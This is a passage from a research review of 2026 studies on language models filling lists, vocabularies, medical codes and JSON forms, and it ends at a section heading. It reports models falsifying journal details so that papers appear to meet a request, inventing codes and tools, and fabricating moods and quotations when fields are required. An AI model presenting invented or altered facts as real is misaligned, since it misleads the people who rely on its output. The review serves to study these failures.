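| Type of entry | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
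|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, correctly shown as a conference paper or preprint | 74.8 | 13.2 | 66.0 | 26.0 |
| Real paper with a false journal | 4.8 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| Invented paper | 8.0 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| None of these errors | 12.4 | 65.2 | 21.2 | 49.2 |

Without reasoning, the models mostly ignored the condition and listed real papers that were not journal articles. With reasoning, they followed it more often but also changed the publication details of more papers so that they appeared to qualify. For example, one answer listed the conference paper "Autoformer" as an IEEE journal article, with volume, issue and page numbers. A reader who searches for the title will find a real paper and may not notice that the journal is wrong.

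Niimi concludes that reasoning replaces open violations of the condition with errors that are harder to detect. That is a risk, but reasoning also greatly increased the share of entries with none of the three errors. The increase in invented papers was clear only for Gemini. For GPT-5.2, the rise from 20 to 27 could be chance.

Every prompt asked for ten papers, so the experiment cannot show how much of the problem came from requesting a fixed number. Letting the models return fewer would help separate the effect of the number from that of the journal condition.

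### Does the right number prevent omissions?

Asking for the correct number of items keeps a model from listing too many, but doesn't supply the ones it is missing, so it can still list wrong items in their place, as often happened in the radiotherapy experiment.

In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated patients who each had one to four medical conditions. A model playing the doctor could ask up to 20 questions before choosing diagnoses from a supplied list. It had to use its own medical knowledge to connect the listed diagnoses with the patient's symptoms.

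None of the six models found the complete set in more than 10% of interviews. In one of the two case collections, GPT-5.6 found it for 27% of patients with one condition, 6% of those with two and none of those with four.

In a further test with 50 patients for each number of conditions, the researchers told the models exactly how many diagnoses to find, "no fewer and no more". This helped when the patient had one condition but had mixed effects when there were two or more. The models still found the complete set less often as the number of conditions rose.

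The models' usual errors help explain the difference. For patients with one condition, they normally listed about two diagnoses, so the count required them to drop one. For patients with four, they normally found only 32% of the true conditions, and the count did not indicate which others to look for.

The test may understate the value of specifying a number, because the sentence that did so replaced an instruction to keep investigating after finding one likely diagnosis. A prompt with both might have worked better. The models also ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

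Another experiment shows more directly that a list can have the right length but the wrong contents. GPT-5.6 read the complete records of 168 patients who each had two respiratory conditions. It was not told how many conditions each patient had, but it gave exactly two diagnoses for 87 patients. Only 44 of those pairs were correct.

The records contained enough information to do better. A simple statistical program identified both conditions in 79% of the same patients, although it had the advantage of training on similar simulated cases.

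GPT-5.6 seems to have focused on whichever condition it encountered first. In a separate group of patients with two equally severe conditions, it found the one whose symptoms came up first in the interview 65% of the time and the other 32% of the time. Making the model ask more questions mostly added wrong diagnoses.

### When the answer key is too short

The right number can be uncertain. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models the records of emergency patients at the time of hospital admission and asked for diagnoses in free text, without specifying how many. The answer key came from the diagnoses billed for the emergency visit, about 1.4 per patient. Models without special training for the task listed between 1.76 and 6.0 per patient, and an experienced clinician working from the same records listed 2.58.

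In the table, precision and recall count only billed diagnoses that the admission record directly supported. The clinician assessed a sample of 1,000 patients, so the clinician's scores are not strictly comparable with the models'.

| Source of the list | Diagnoses per patient | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 2.58 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.43 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5, after five examples of short lists | 2.21 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
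| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.78 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, after five examples of short lists | 2.76 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

A billing record is an imperfect standard for these lists. A doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lung may order a scan that rules it out, so the clot never appears on the bill. The scoring then counts the clot as an error, even though listing it at admission was reasonable. The written record also omits much of what a doctor at the bedside would use to rule out conditions, such as how the patient looks and breathes.

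The key also includes diagnoses that nobody could have made from the admission record. A language model that checked the labels found no support for 30% of them, often because the evidence arrived later. Li and colleagues therefore excluded the unsupported labels from the scores.

Showing the models examples of short lists made their own lists closer in length to the answer key. Claude's precision rose from 0.17 to 0.28, while its recall fell from 0.83 to 0.68. GPT-5.5's recall fell even more, and its precision rose by only 0.03, because shortening its lists removed true diagnoses almost as readily as wrong ones.

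The order of the diagnoses somewhat supports the idea that models begin with what they know best. When Li and colleagues kept only the first five entries, Claude's recall was 0.81 and GPT-5.5's was 0.77. Keeping only the first entry lowered the leading models' recall by 0.16 to 0.20, so that entry accounted for roughly three quarters of the true diagnoses in the first five.

Whether the remaining entries are worth including depends on what a missed diagnosis costs. Li and colleagues separately scored six conditions that need urgent treatment, including heart attack, sepsis and stroke:

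- The clinician had a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.44.
- Claude had a recall of 0.85 and a precision of roughly 0.26.
- A small model that the researchers had trained on the billed diagnoses had a recall of 0.54 and a precision of 0.78.

These figures allow an estimate of which list would do the least harm on average. The trained model's list is best if an omission is less than about 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the clinician's if it is between about 3.5 and 20 times as bad, and Claude's above that. The boundaries are rough, partly because the scores come from different samples of patients. But missing a heart attack could plausibly be more than 20 times as bad as an unnecessary check, in which case Claude's list would be the best of the three despite its many false alarms.

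## Choosing from a supplied vocabulary

When the prompt contains a closed vocabulary, a model listing side effects only has to pick the names that apply instead of producing them from memory. That tends to be easier. In the radiotherapy experiment, all seven models found more of the true side effects when they could choose from a list.

A supplied list also fixes the wording. Three free-form answers might contain "lymphedema", "swollen arm" and "fluid build-up", and someone has to decide whether they mean the same thing. When "lymphedema" is the only permitted term, a program can compare the answers directly. The program can also check whether an entry is on the list, whereas checking a free-form entry takes a search or an expert.

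A model given a list of allowed terms can still choose one that does not apply, and the list may lack a term that does. Unless software enforces the vocabulary, the model may also write something that is not on the list.

### Recommending tools from an inventory of 82

Menxhiqi and Marinova (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation*, tested how well models keep to an inventory. They work on Online-CADCOM, a website that recommends software to electronics engineers from a list of 82 tools. They sent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 6,912 requests about circuit board design, circuit board calculations, power supplies and transformers. They tested one set of models in January 2026 and a newer set from the same companies in February.

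The prompts combined three components:

- **Records:** database entries describing the relevant tools, along with the names of all 82.
- **Vocabulary:** the 82 names, repeated at several points, with an instruction to recommend nothing else.
- **JSON:** an instruction to answer in a JSON layout that included fields for a tool's name and identifier.

The table gives the percentage of recommended names that were not in the inventory. Each figure is an average over three models, one from each company, with reasoning modes off.

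| Prompt | January models | February models |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 65.3 | 66.7 |
| Records | 22.1 | 19.1 |
| Vocabulary | 12.2 | 8.2 |
| JSON | 75.4 | 81.8 |
| Records and vocabulary | 11.0 | 8.1 |
| All three | 6.8 | 7.5 |

The vocabulary alone accounted for most of the reduction. Some of its effect came from the instruction rather than the names themselves, because the records also contained all 82 names but led to about twice as many recommendations outside the inventory.

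#### What the unconstrained rate measures

The fall from about 66% to about 10% exaggerates the improvement in accuracy. The unconstrained prompt did not include the inventory, so the model had no information about which tools the website covers. In one unconstrained answer, GPT-5.2 recommended Altium Designer, OrCAD and Cadence Allegro. All three are real circuit-board design products, but the answer scored 100% for hallucination because none of them is among the 82 tools in the inventory.

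One of the researchers looked up the 197 most common names from outside the inventory. Of the mentions of these names, 59.3% referred to real tools, 22.6% were slightly different names for tools in the inventory, and 18.0% were general labels such as "Practical Tips". None referred to invented tools.

The models may still have invented some names. The audit left out more than 2,600 rarer names, about a quarter of the mentions, and inventions would probably be among them because made-up names vary more than the names of popular products. But most of what the headline figure counts as hallucination is outside the vocabulary without being invented.

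#### Did asking for JSON make the answers worse?

With JSON as the only constraint, the share of names outside the inventory rose by 10 points for the January models and 15 points for the February ones. Menxhiqi and Marinova suspect that the required name fields lead models to enter something, but they did not test a version that allowed an empty field.

Part of the rise comes from how the scoring program finds names. In JSON, it reads them from the fields meant for tools. In free text, it searches for the 82 known names, a list of other well-known products, and typical endings such as "Designer" or "Simulator", so it can miss an unfamiliar tool there but rarely misses one from the inventory.

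The researchers tested the program on 50 answers, 25 in unconstrained free text and 25 in JSON with all three components. The program found 485 names and missed 28, 27 of them in the free text. If between a third and a half of the 485 came from free text, and the missed names were all outside the inventory, the true unconstrained rate would be about 69% to 71% instead of 66%. That would explain three to five points of the increase.

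Labels such as "Practical Tips" could explain more of the increase. The program counts a heading as a tool when the model puts it in a field for tool names, but ignores the same heading in free text. Such an entry is a mistake in filling in the form, but no engineer would take it for software. The remaining increase may be real, but it is smaller and less certain than it appears in the table.

JSON did no overall harm when the prompt also contained the records and the vocabulary. The average rate fell slightly, mainly because of Anthropic's models. Nobody tested the vocabulary with JSON but without the records, though that combination is probably common.

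#### The names that remained

Even with all three components, 49.5% of answers contained at least one name from outside the inventory, and 17.5% contained a real tool from outside it. Among the February models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of outside names, at 13.3% of the names it gave, compared with 3.3% for GPT-5.2. Since Claude recommended 19 tools per answer, 92% of its answers included at least one outside name. Turning on the models' reasoning modes did not help.

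Software could eliminate these entries by enforcing the vocabulary in the name field or by deleting them afterwards. Neither method would improve the choice among the 82 tools. The study measured only whether each recommended tool was in the inventory, so a model could recommend a transformer calculator to someone laying out a circuit board and still get a perfect score. The study also did not measure omissions.

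### Medical codes that do not exist

The 82 names take up only about 200 tokens, but some vocabularies are thousands of times longer. SNOMED CT, a catalogue of medical concepts, gives each concept a numeric code, such as 46621007 for atelectasis, a collapse of lung tissue. Hospitals use these codes to exchange records between different computer systems.

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked three models to assign SNOMED CT codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. They set four tasks:

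- Find the medical phrases, state each one's exact position in the text and give its code.
- Find the phrases and give their codes, without counting characters.
- Give exactly one code for every phrase on a supplied list.
- Find the phrases, then choose each code from five candidates that a search program had retrieved.

The table gives the percentage of distinct codes that did not exist in the current US edition.

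| Task | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases, positions and codes | 19.5 | 42.2 | 55.0 |
| Phrases and codes | 28.3 | 24.9 | 34.5 |
| One code for every supplied phrase | 38.2 | 34.5 | 52.5 |
| Choice among five candidates | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When the prompt supplied no candidate codes, between 19% and 55% of the distinct codes in the output did not exist. When every use of a code is counted, the range is 11% to 19%. The second range is lower because many non-existent codes appeared only once or a few times, and a count of distinct codes gives them the same weight as codes that appeared hundreds of times.

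Most of the non-existent codes were inventions that a simple program could catch. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is calculated from the others, and it was wrong in most of the invented codes. Other codes were real but came from another catalogue. For MCV, a measure of red blood cell size, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave 787-2, which is a correct code for that test in LOINC.

Real codes for the wrong concept were a bigger problem than nonexistent ones. When Claude Opus received the phrases, 45% of its codes were correct, 41% were real codes for the wrong concept, and 14% did not exist. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 30%, 56% and 14%. Checking the codes against the catalogue would not catch any of the misapplied ones.

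#### A code for every phrase

Models produced more non-existent codes when they were given the right phrases than when they had to find the phrases themselves, which Born and colleagues call a paradox. The share of distinct codes that did not exist rose by 10 percentage points for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, and by 18 for Claude Sonnet.

This is probably because a model looking for phrases can skip those it cannot code, such as an obscure abbreviation. When the prompt demands exactly one code for each phrase and doesn't allow the model to leave any uncoded, it has to answer for the hard ones too. Every supplied phrase had a valid code, so the lack of a correct answer cannot explain the invented codes.

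The evidence for this effect is mixed. The increase was only 0.7 to 2.7 points when every use of a code was counted. Compared with the task that also asked for positions, supplying the phrases increased the share of distinct codes that did not exist only for GPT-5.2. The prompt asking for positions let the models enter a row of zeros for uncertain cases, but it also required them to count characters, which they did badly.

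#### Few inventions but low scores

Compared with supplying codes from memory, choosing among five candidates nearly eliminated non-existent codes but lowered precision and recall for all three models. Claude Opus's precision fell from 0.68 to 0.20, and its recall fell from 0.55 to 0.25.

Another score in the same study, however, improved from 0.09 to 0.15 when Claude Opus had candidates. This score measures how much the text a model assigns to each code overlaps with the answer key's text for that code, and it weights rare and common codes equally. It is therefore unclear whether the candidates made the coding less accurate overall, though neither score indicates that the result was good.

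The answer key also deserves caution. The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and they used that system to relabel the test data. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then removed 13% of the new labels. Emtelligent's system scored an F1 of 0.90 on the relabelled data. Born and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair and include the score only as an upper limit.

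The relabelling can also make a reasonable answer from another model look wrong. In one summary, the code for "Creat" is "Creatinine measurement" in the original key and "Creatinine measurement, serum" in the new one, so a model that gives the original code gets no credit in an exact comparison. The models were also prompted to include medications, which the new labels leave out, so correct drug codes may have counted as errors.

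These problems affect precision and recall, but not the main finding about non-existent codes, because anyone can check whether a code is in the catalogue.

### True items that the shortlist leaves out

A model that must choose from a shortlist cannot choose a concept that the search missed. In the SNOMED CT experiment, the search program compared each phrase, without the surrounding note, to the full names of the concepts and kept the five closest. The correct concept for "K" in a list of blood results is "Serum potassium measurement", but a search for the letter K could easily miss it.

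The scores do not measure how often the correct code was among the five. Low recall could mean that the search missed the code or that the model rejected it, and the two problems need different solutions.

If the shortlist contains a share s of the true items, recall cannot exceed s, and F1 cannot exceed 2s/(1 + s) even with perfect precision.

In an extreme case from *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), the task was to label European Union laws with topics from a list of 100, and a search program first cut the list to 32 for each law. These shortlists contained only 31.2% of the true topics, so no model choosing from them could score an F1 above about 0.48. The search did no better than chance, since 32 topics picked at random would contain 32% of the true ones on average. A model that accepts long prompts could have read all 100 topics instead.

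### Allowing several matches

The SNOMED CT prompt asked for one code per phrase, but some questions have several correct answers. Purja Pun and colleagues studied such a case, translating disease codes between editions of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). One older code, for mosquito-borne haemorrhagic fever, corresponds to two newer ones, for dengue haemorrhagic fever and chikungunya.

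In *Managing Map Cardinality in Automatic Disease Classification Mapping* (Purja Pun, Basilakis and colleagues, 2026), a search program found about five candidates for each code. The model Qwen3-8B then had to select all candidates with the same or nearly the same meaning, and could return an empty list if there were none.

The researchers compared the language model's choices with those of two methods that chose without one. The first, a select-all baseline, kept the top five candidates. The second kept a pair of codes if either code was the closest match to the other. The table gives precision, recall and F1 for diseases of the digestive system. CM and AM denote the American and Australian versions.

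| Translation | All five candidates | Closest matches | Model's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM | 0.21 / 0.90 / 0.34 | 0.58 / 0.85 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.85 / 0.77 |
| ICD-10-CM to ICD-9-CM | 0.20 / 0.87 / 0.33 | 0.55 / 0.73 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.80 / 0.71 |
| ICD-10-AM to ICD-11 | 0.19 / 0.74 / 0.30 | 0.39 / 0.68 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.64 / 0.54 |
| ICD-11 to ICD-10-AM | 0.19 / 0.71 / 0.30 | 0.59 / 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.54 / 0.53 / 0.53 |

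Most codes have only one match, so keeping all five candidates limits precision to about 0.20. The model's precision was far higher. This is stronger evidence of judgement than the radiotherapy experiment could give, because most terms on that list were correct. The model's advantage over the closest-match method was smaller, and in the last row it did slightly worse than that method.

The table also helps separate matches the search missed from matches the model rejected. In the first row, the top five candidates included 90% of the true matches and the model's selection included 85%, so the search missed about 10% and the model rejected about 5% more. In the last row, the search missed 29% and the model rejected another 18%. These figures are approximate because the model's shortlist was slightly longer than five and contained up to four percentage points more of the true matches.

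Allowing the model to return an empty list made little difference. In the last row, more than a quarter of the true matches were missing from the top five, yet the model selected at least one candidate for 99% of the codes. It must often have chosen something similar when the correct code was not there. Some of these choices were close enough to be useful, such as the broader category that contains the correct code.

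Lengthening the shortlist from five candidates to seven or ten barely improved recall and often lowered precision. Most of the additional candidates were related conditions that could mislead the model.

### Long lists

Putting the whole vocabulary in the prompt avoids the shortlist's limit. Menxhiqi and Marinova estimate that 1,000 tool names would take about 2,500 tokens, and they expect 10,000 names to exceed most models' limits. But at that rate, 10,000 names would take about 25,000 tokens, which many current models can accept. It is harder to know whether a model can still choose well from so many names.

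In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions with one correct answer among 5 to 640 options. On a medical diagnosis test, GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Three open models did much worse, and none exceeded about 9% with 640 options.

The length of the prompt explains little of this. When the researchers added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to the diagnosis questions, the open models lost at most 8.5 points of accuracy. By contrast, going from 5 to 160 options cut the accuracy of the weakest open model, Phi-4-mini, from 85% to 9%. Some decline is to be expected, because a longer list is likely to contain more options that resemble the correct one.

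Two changes to the procedure each improved the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by about 20 points with 160 options:

- **Splitting the list:** the model chooses one option from each small group, and the chosen options then compete in further rounds.
- **Shuffling the list:** the model answers several times with the options in different orders, and a program combines the answers.

Both require more computation. Splitting would also need a different rule for questions with several correct answers, because choosing one option from each group would discard all but one of the correct answers in that group.

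A longer vocabulary may also lead a model to write more terms from outside it. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, asked Mistral-7B to sort political texts into categories. About 1% of its answers were invalid with 8 or 12 categories, compared with 8.6% with 49. The texts also differed, so the number of categories may not be the only cause.

Larger models do not necessarily keep to a vocabulary better. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, models with 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters produced 22, 17 and 29 different topics outside the set they had learned.

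### The order of the list

If a model is more likely to choose terms near the top of a list, whoever arranges the list unintentionally influences the answer. Eicher and Irgolič (2024), in *Compensatory Biases Under Cognitive Load*, measured this in two now-obsolete models, GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant 1.2. The prompt asked for any three items from a shuffled list of 5 to 26 letters or numbers, so no choice was better than another.

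GPT-3.5 returned the first three items, in order, far more often than random choice would, which is 1.7% of the time with five items and almost never with 26. Claude Instant rarely returned the first three and tended to favour the third item. Asking for JSON in the same request made both models more likely to return the first three. Letting the model choose in ordinary text and format the answer in a second request reduced that tendency by 37% to 81%.

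Newer models differ in their preferences for list positions. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found in a recommendation experiment that most models chose almost evenly from all positions, while Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred early ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite preference in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice questions. When it saw the four answers without the question, it chose the first only 9% of the time. The figure hardly changed when numbers or Cyrillic letters replaced A to D, so the position mattered more than the label.

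The order of options seems to matter most when a model has no strong preference among them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that order mainly affected choices between two options of similar value. In a test described in *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Tamba tried every order of the answers on four models and could detect an effect only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models could probably pick out most of the correct answers in any position.

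This would help explain why order matters so much in long lists, where the correct answer is harder to identify. In the diagnosis test with 160 options, Lin and colleagues spread the correct answers evenly through the list, but Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth, and Qwen3-30B made 46%. The same tendency appeared when the researchers numbered the options backwards.

These experiments mostly asked for a single choice. When a prompt asks for every term that applies, a preference for early terms could make the model omit terms further down the list. Someone who uses a long vocabulary can check for this by shuffling the terms and comparing the answers.

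### Familiar names with unfamiliar definitions

A model can also choose the wrong term by relying on the term's usual meaning instead of the definition in the prompt. Organisations often define categories in their own way. For instance, a charity's records might count an event as a "protest" only if more than ten people attend.

Mishra and colleagues tested whether models follow label definitions by swapping them, so that "march" might be defined as a rally. They counted how often Mistral-7B followed the new definition and how often it used the label as the original data did.

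| Texts | Categories | Followed the new definition (%) | Kept the original use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in the United States | 8 | 10.8 | 55.8 |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9 | 20.9 |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.2 | 30.3 |

Most of the remaining answers were other categories from the list, which matched neither version.

Training Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on correctly labelled examples made them more accurate with the ordinary definitions, but also made them keep applying those definitions more often after the definitions had changed. High accuracy on data labelled under the old definitions is therefore weak evidence that a model will apply a revised one.

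Swapping definitions is a harsh test, because real organisations usually narrow or widen a familiar meaning rather than replace it. A model might handle those smaller changes better, or it might overlook them more easily. The models followed the new definitions much more often when the prompt included examples labelled the new way. Examples labelled the old way shifted the answers back towards the old meaning, so anyone who revises a definition should also relabel the examples.

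## Required fields and the option to report missing evidence

If a support ticket contains no evidence of the customer's mood, a required mood field with no option such as "unknown" forces the model to either invent a mood or break the format.

Software that enforces schemas makes required fields common. According to OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs*, developers must mark every field as required. They can make a value optional by also allowing null, but they have to remember to do so. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a tool that derives schemas from Java code and marks every field as required, even those the developer has labelled optional.

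OpenAI warns that a model may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling it to return empty values in that case. That instruction may not always work. In the forum post *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a developer who used a similar instruction reported that GPT-5.2 filled an invoice form with made-up values when the input was empty. The developer saw this on OpenAI's test page but could not reproduce it by calling the model directly.

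An invented value can do more harm when software acts on it. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who wanted to add a company's stock to a watchlist but had not yet named the company. The model filled in Apple and added its stock. When the user named the company, the model added the correct stock but left Apple's on the list.

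### The same question in three formats

Usman tested whether the format affects how often models invent an answer. The inputs were 40 social media posts on subjects such as health claims and parenting. Each came with the number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting, in three formats:

- **Free text:** two to four sentences.
- **A form with an escape option:** every field accepted "insufficient_evidence" or null.
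- **A form with required fields:** the model had to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and give a representative quotation.

The study has two main measures. The coerced fabrication rate is the share of answers to the required form that contain a concrete value for something the input gives no information about. The escape utilisation rate is 100% minus the fabrication rate on the form with an escape option. A model that refused in prose would therefore score well on the second measure without using the option.

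A program scored the forms, and another language model judged the free text. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained a fabrication, with the models in order of their free-text rate. Each cell covers 40 trials, except those for Opus's two forms, which cover 53 each.

| Model | Free text | Escape option | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
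| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 provides the clearest evidence that the format matters. It fabricated a reaction in one of 40 free-text answers, never when it had the option to report missing evidence, and every time when the fields were required. In one case, it reported that opinion was mixed and listed three themes from replies it had not seen.

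The nine open-weight models fabricated in an average of 91% of free-text answers, so the form can't be the main cause of fabrication for most of them. The option to report missing evidence didn't help them much either, as they still fabricated 94% of the time on average. Only Gemma 4 26B avoided fabrication in a substantial share of trials with this option.

Ten of the 13 models fabricated in 100% of trials with required fields, partly because of the test's design. Usman counts any choice of sentiment as a fabrication, and the form accepts nothing else, so a model can score below 100% only by breaking the format. Haiku did this in all 40 trials, explaining in prose why it could not fill in the form honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. Sonnet, which is larger than Haiku, filled in the form with invented content 90% of the time, with or without an option to report missing evidence.

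### Enforcing the form and forbidding guesses

The models in this test could break the format because the prompt showed the schema but did not enforce it. Usman also enforced the schema on five of the open-weight models, which fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape option and in 100% with one. In about 200 trials with the option, no model used it for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation. Two models used it 12 times in total for a less important field, the level of controversy. In a typical case, the model reported a positive reaction, listed three themes and made up a quotation, then entered "insufficient_evidence" for controversy.

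Usman interprets this as the models avoiding the option wherever using it would mean giving up an answer. A simpler explanation is that they did not detect that the replies were missing, since all five had fabricated in at least 82% of their free-text answers. The test shows that models may not use an available option, but not how enforcement would affect a model that usually reports missing evidence, such as GPT-5.5.

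Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested an enforced escape option on small models that sometimes declined to answer. Three Qwen3 models had to choose one of ten software tools for a user's request, or "None" if none was suitable. Lee ran the test in English and Korean, with 200 requests that matched none of the tools.

Enforcement clearly reduced the share of correct "None" answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and had no clear effect in the other two. The largest model's score in English fell from 57% to 48%. When one of the tools was suitable, however, enforcement improved accuracy in every combination. It seems to have made the models more likely to name a tool, whether or not one was suitable.

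Some of the loss came from shorter answers. The models could write up to 256 tokens without enforcement, but only one line with it. For the smallest model in Korean, the one-line limit alone lowered the score by 20 points, and restricting the choices then raised it by 19.5. Letting a model reason before it chooses might therefore help preserve correct "None" answers.

Usman also tried telling models not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. This instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the free-text task. With required fields, it made no difference for GPT-5.5 and three of the open-weight models. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to zero because it entered null everywhere, although the form did not allow null. Opus's rate stayed low.

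Each model had only ten trials with this instruction, and ten fabrications in ten trials are compatible with a true fabrication rate as low as 72%. Usman concludes that the schema overrides the instruction, but no answer could satisfy both. The instruction would make more sense alongside an escape option, and Usman reports no results for that combination.

### Fixed choices and text fields

The second part of the study used 20 support tickets for untranscribed phone calls, with details such as the length of the call, its priority and how often the customer had been in touch before. GPT-5.5 fabricated nothing in free text or with an escape option, but did so in all 20 trials with required fields. The rate varied widely between fields:

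| Required field | Trials with invented content |
|---|---|
| Customer's mood, from a fixed list | 20 of 20 |
| List of main complaints | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation, in free text | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available" in the quotation field, which accepted free text. The mood field accepted only values from a fixed list that had no option for missing evidence, so the model entered a mood such as "frustrated".

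"Frustrated" is a plausible guess for a high-priority ticket from someone who has already contacted the company three times, and a human employee might make it too. But recording it as the customer's mood presents the guess as an observation. A form with a separate field for guesses could keep the information and avoid this error.

When a model writes "no quote available" in a text field, a program may display the phrase as the customer's words. Null avoids this problem because it has one fixed form that a program can easily detect.

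### The cost of breaking the format

None of the three Claude models invented anything about the customers. When fields were required, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose in all 20 trials. Opus returned valid JSON, but used its own fields to give a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Usman calls this a structured refusal.

All of these answers would fail a check against the original schema. An honest refusal could look the same as a crash to the company running the software. A refusal also discards information the model could have supplied. If one of ten fields has no answer, a refusal leaves all ten empty, whereas an escape option would leave only that one empty.

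An automatic retry could make matters worse. Models often padded short lists when these were returned with an error message. A model that has refused to fill in a form might likewise fill it in on the second attempt, though Usman did not test this.

Enforcing a schema prevents a model from refusing in prose. OpenAI provides a separate place for refusals, but describes it as being for requests the model declines for safety reasons. Usman enforced the schema only on open-weight models, so the low fabrication rates of Haiku and Opus may not hold in products that enforce one. Of the study's combinations of model and format, only GPT-5.5 with an escape option never fabricated or broke the format.

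### How far the results extend

*PhantomFill* is the work of one researcher and used a small sample for each condition. GPT-5.5's change from 0% to 100% is large enough that sample size matters little, but the posts came from templates and resemble one another, so the results may not carry over to other inputs. The main tests also used only inputs that supported no answer, whereas most real forms have some fields that the model can fill. When the tickets did include a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they were not refusing every form.

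Results also varied with the subject. Sonnet described imaginary crowds in 90% of trials but never an imaginary customer. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage models from attributing words to an individual more than from summarising a crowd. The ticket form may also have contributed by asking for the customer's exact words, which made the missing transcript hard to overlook.

A prompt's wording can also affect how often a model declines to answer. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), models had to rate a patient's pain from a transcript that contained no information about it. GPT-5.2 declined only 18% of the time under one wording of a prompt that pressed for an answer, but two other wordings produced no such drop. Usman used the same question in every format, so the formats can be compared, but it is unclear how much the rates depend on that question.

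### "Unknown" in medical forms

Confusing "unknown" with "no" can be dangerous in medicine. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, studied scores that doctors calculate from a patient's symptoms and test results, such as the HEART score for chest pain. A HEART score of 0–3 indicates low risk, 4–6 moderate risk, and 7 or more high risk.

A language model read each note and marked every input as present, absent or unknown. It had to support each finding with an exact quotation, and a program changed the entry to unknown if the quotation was not in the note. The program then worked out which scores were still possible.

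Suppose a patient has 2 documented points and the record lacks a blood test result worth up to 2 more. The score could be from 2 to 4, so the risk could be low or moderate, and the program requests the result from the clinician. If the patient instead has 0 documented points, the score can't exceed 2, so the risk is low whatever the result and the program doesn't request it.

On 1,200 synthetic cases, this method chose the right risk category 99.4% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 reading the notes. When the program treated missing findings as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and it put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. These rates would differ in an ordinary clinic, partly because Vera Zúñiga deliberately made half the notes too incomplete to determine the category. But real documents often have similar gaps, and only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough information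 to determine the category.

The models used "unknown" far more reliably here than in *PhantomFill*. Haiku wrongly marked an undocumented finding as absent in about one in 45 cases. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, the method was 99.8% accurate. The difference may come from the task, since looking for a recorded symptom leaves less room for inference than judging a crowd's mood. The quotation check also helped by changing unsupported entries to "unknown" without relying on the model.

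Vera Zúñiga also let Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than any in Usman's test, manage the whole process and ask its own questions. It was 99.6% accurate and answered too early in 0.2% of cases. The rate of early answers rose to 2.7% when the simulated clinician sometimes gave a wrong answer or had no answer.

Unsupported answers were more common in other medical tests. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) includes 1,500 questions about facts missing from patients' records, for which the right answer is always "insufficient information". Four models gave some other answer between 9% and 30% of the time when they had the full record, and between 1% and 12% of the time when they had only the last visit. A longer record may provide more material for a plausible answer.

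Developers can look for unsupported values even if a model does not report that evidence is missing. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes a system that makes two requests about each document, one for the value of a particular field and one for any relevant values the document contains. If a value appears only in the first answer, the system treats it as doubtful.

### Choosing "unknown" when the answer is available

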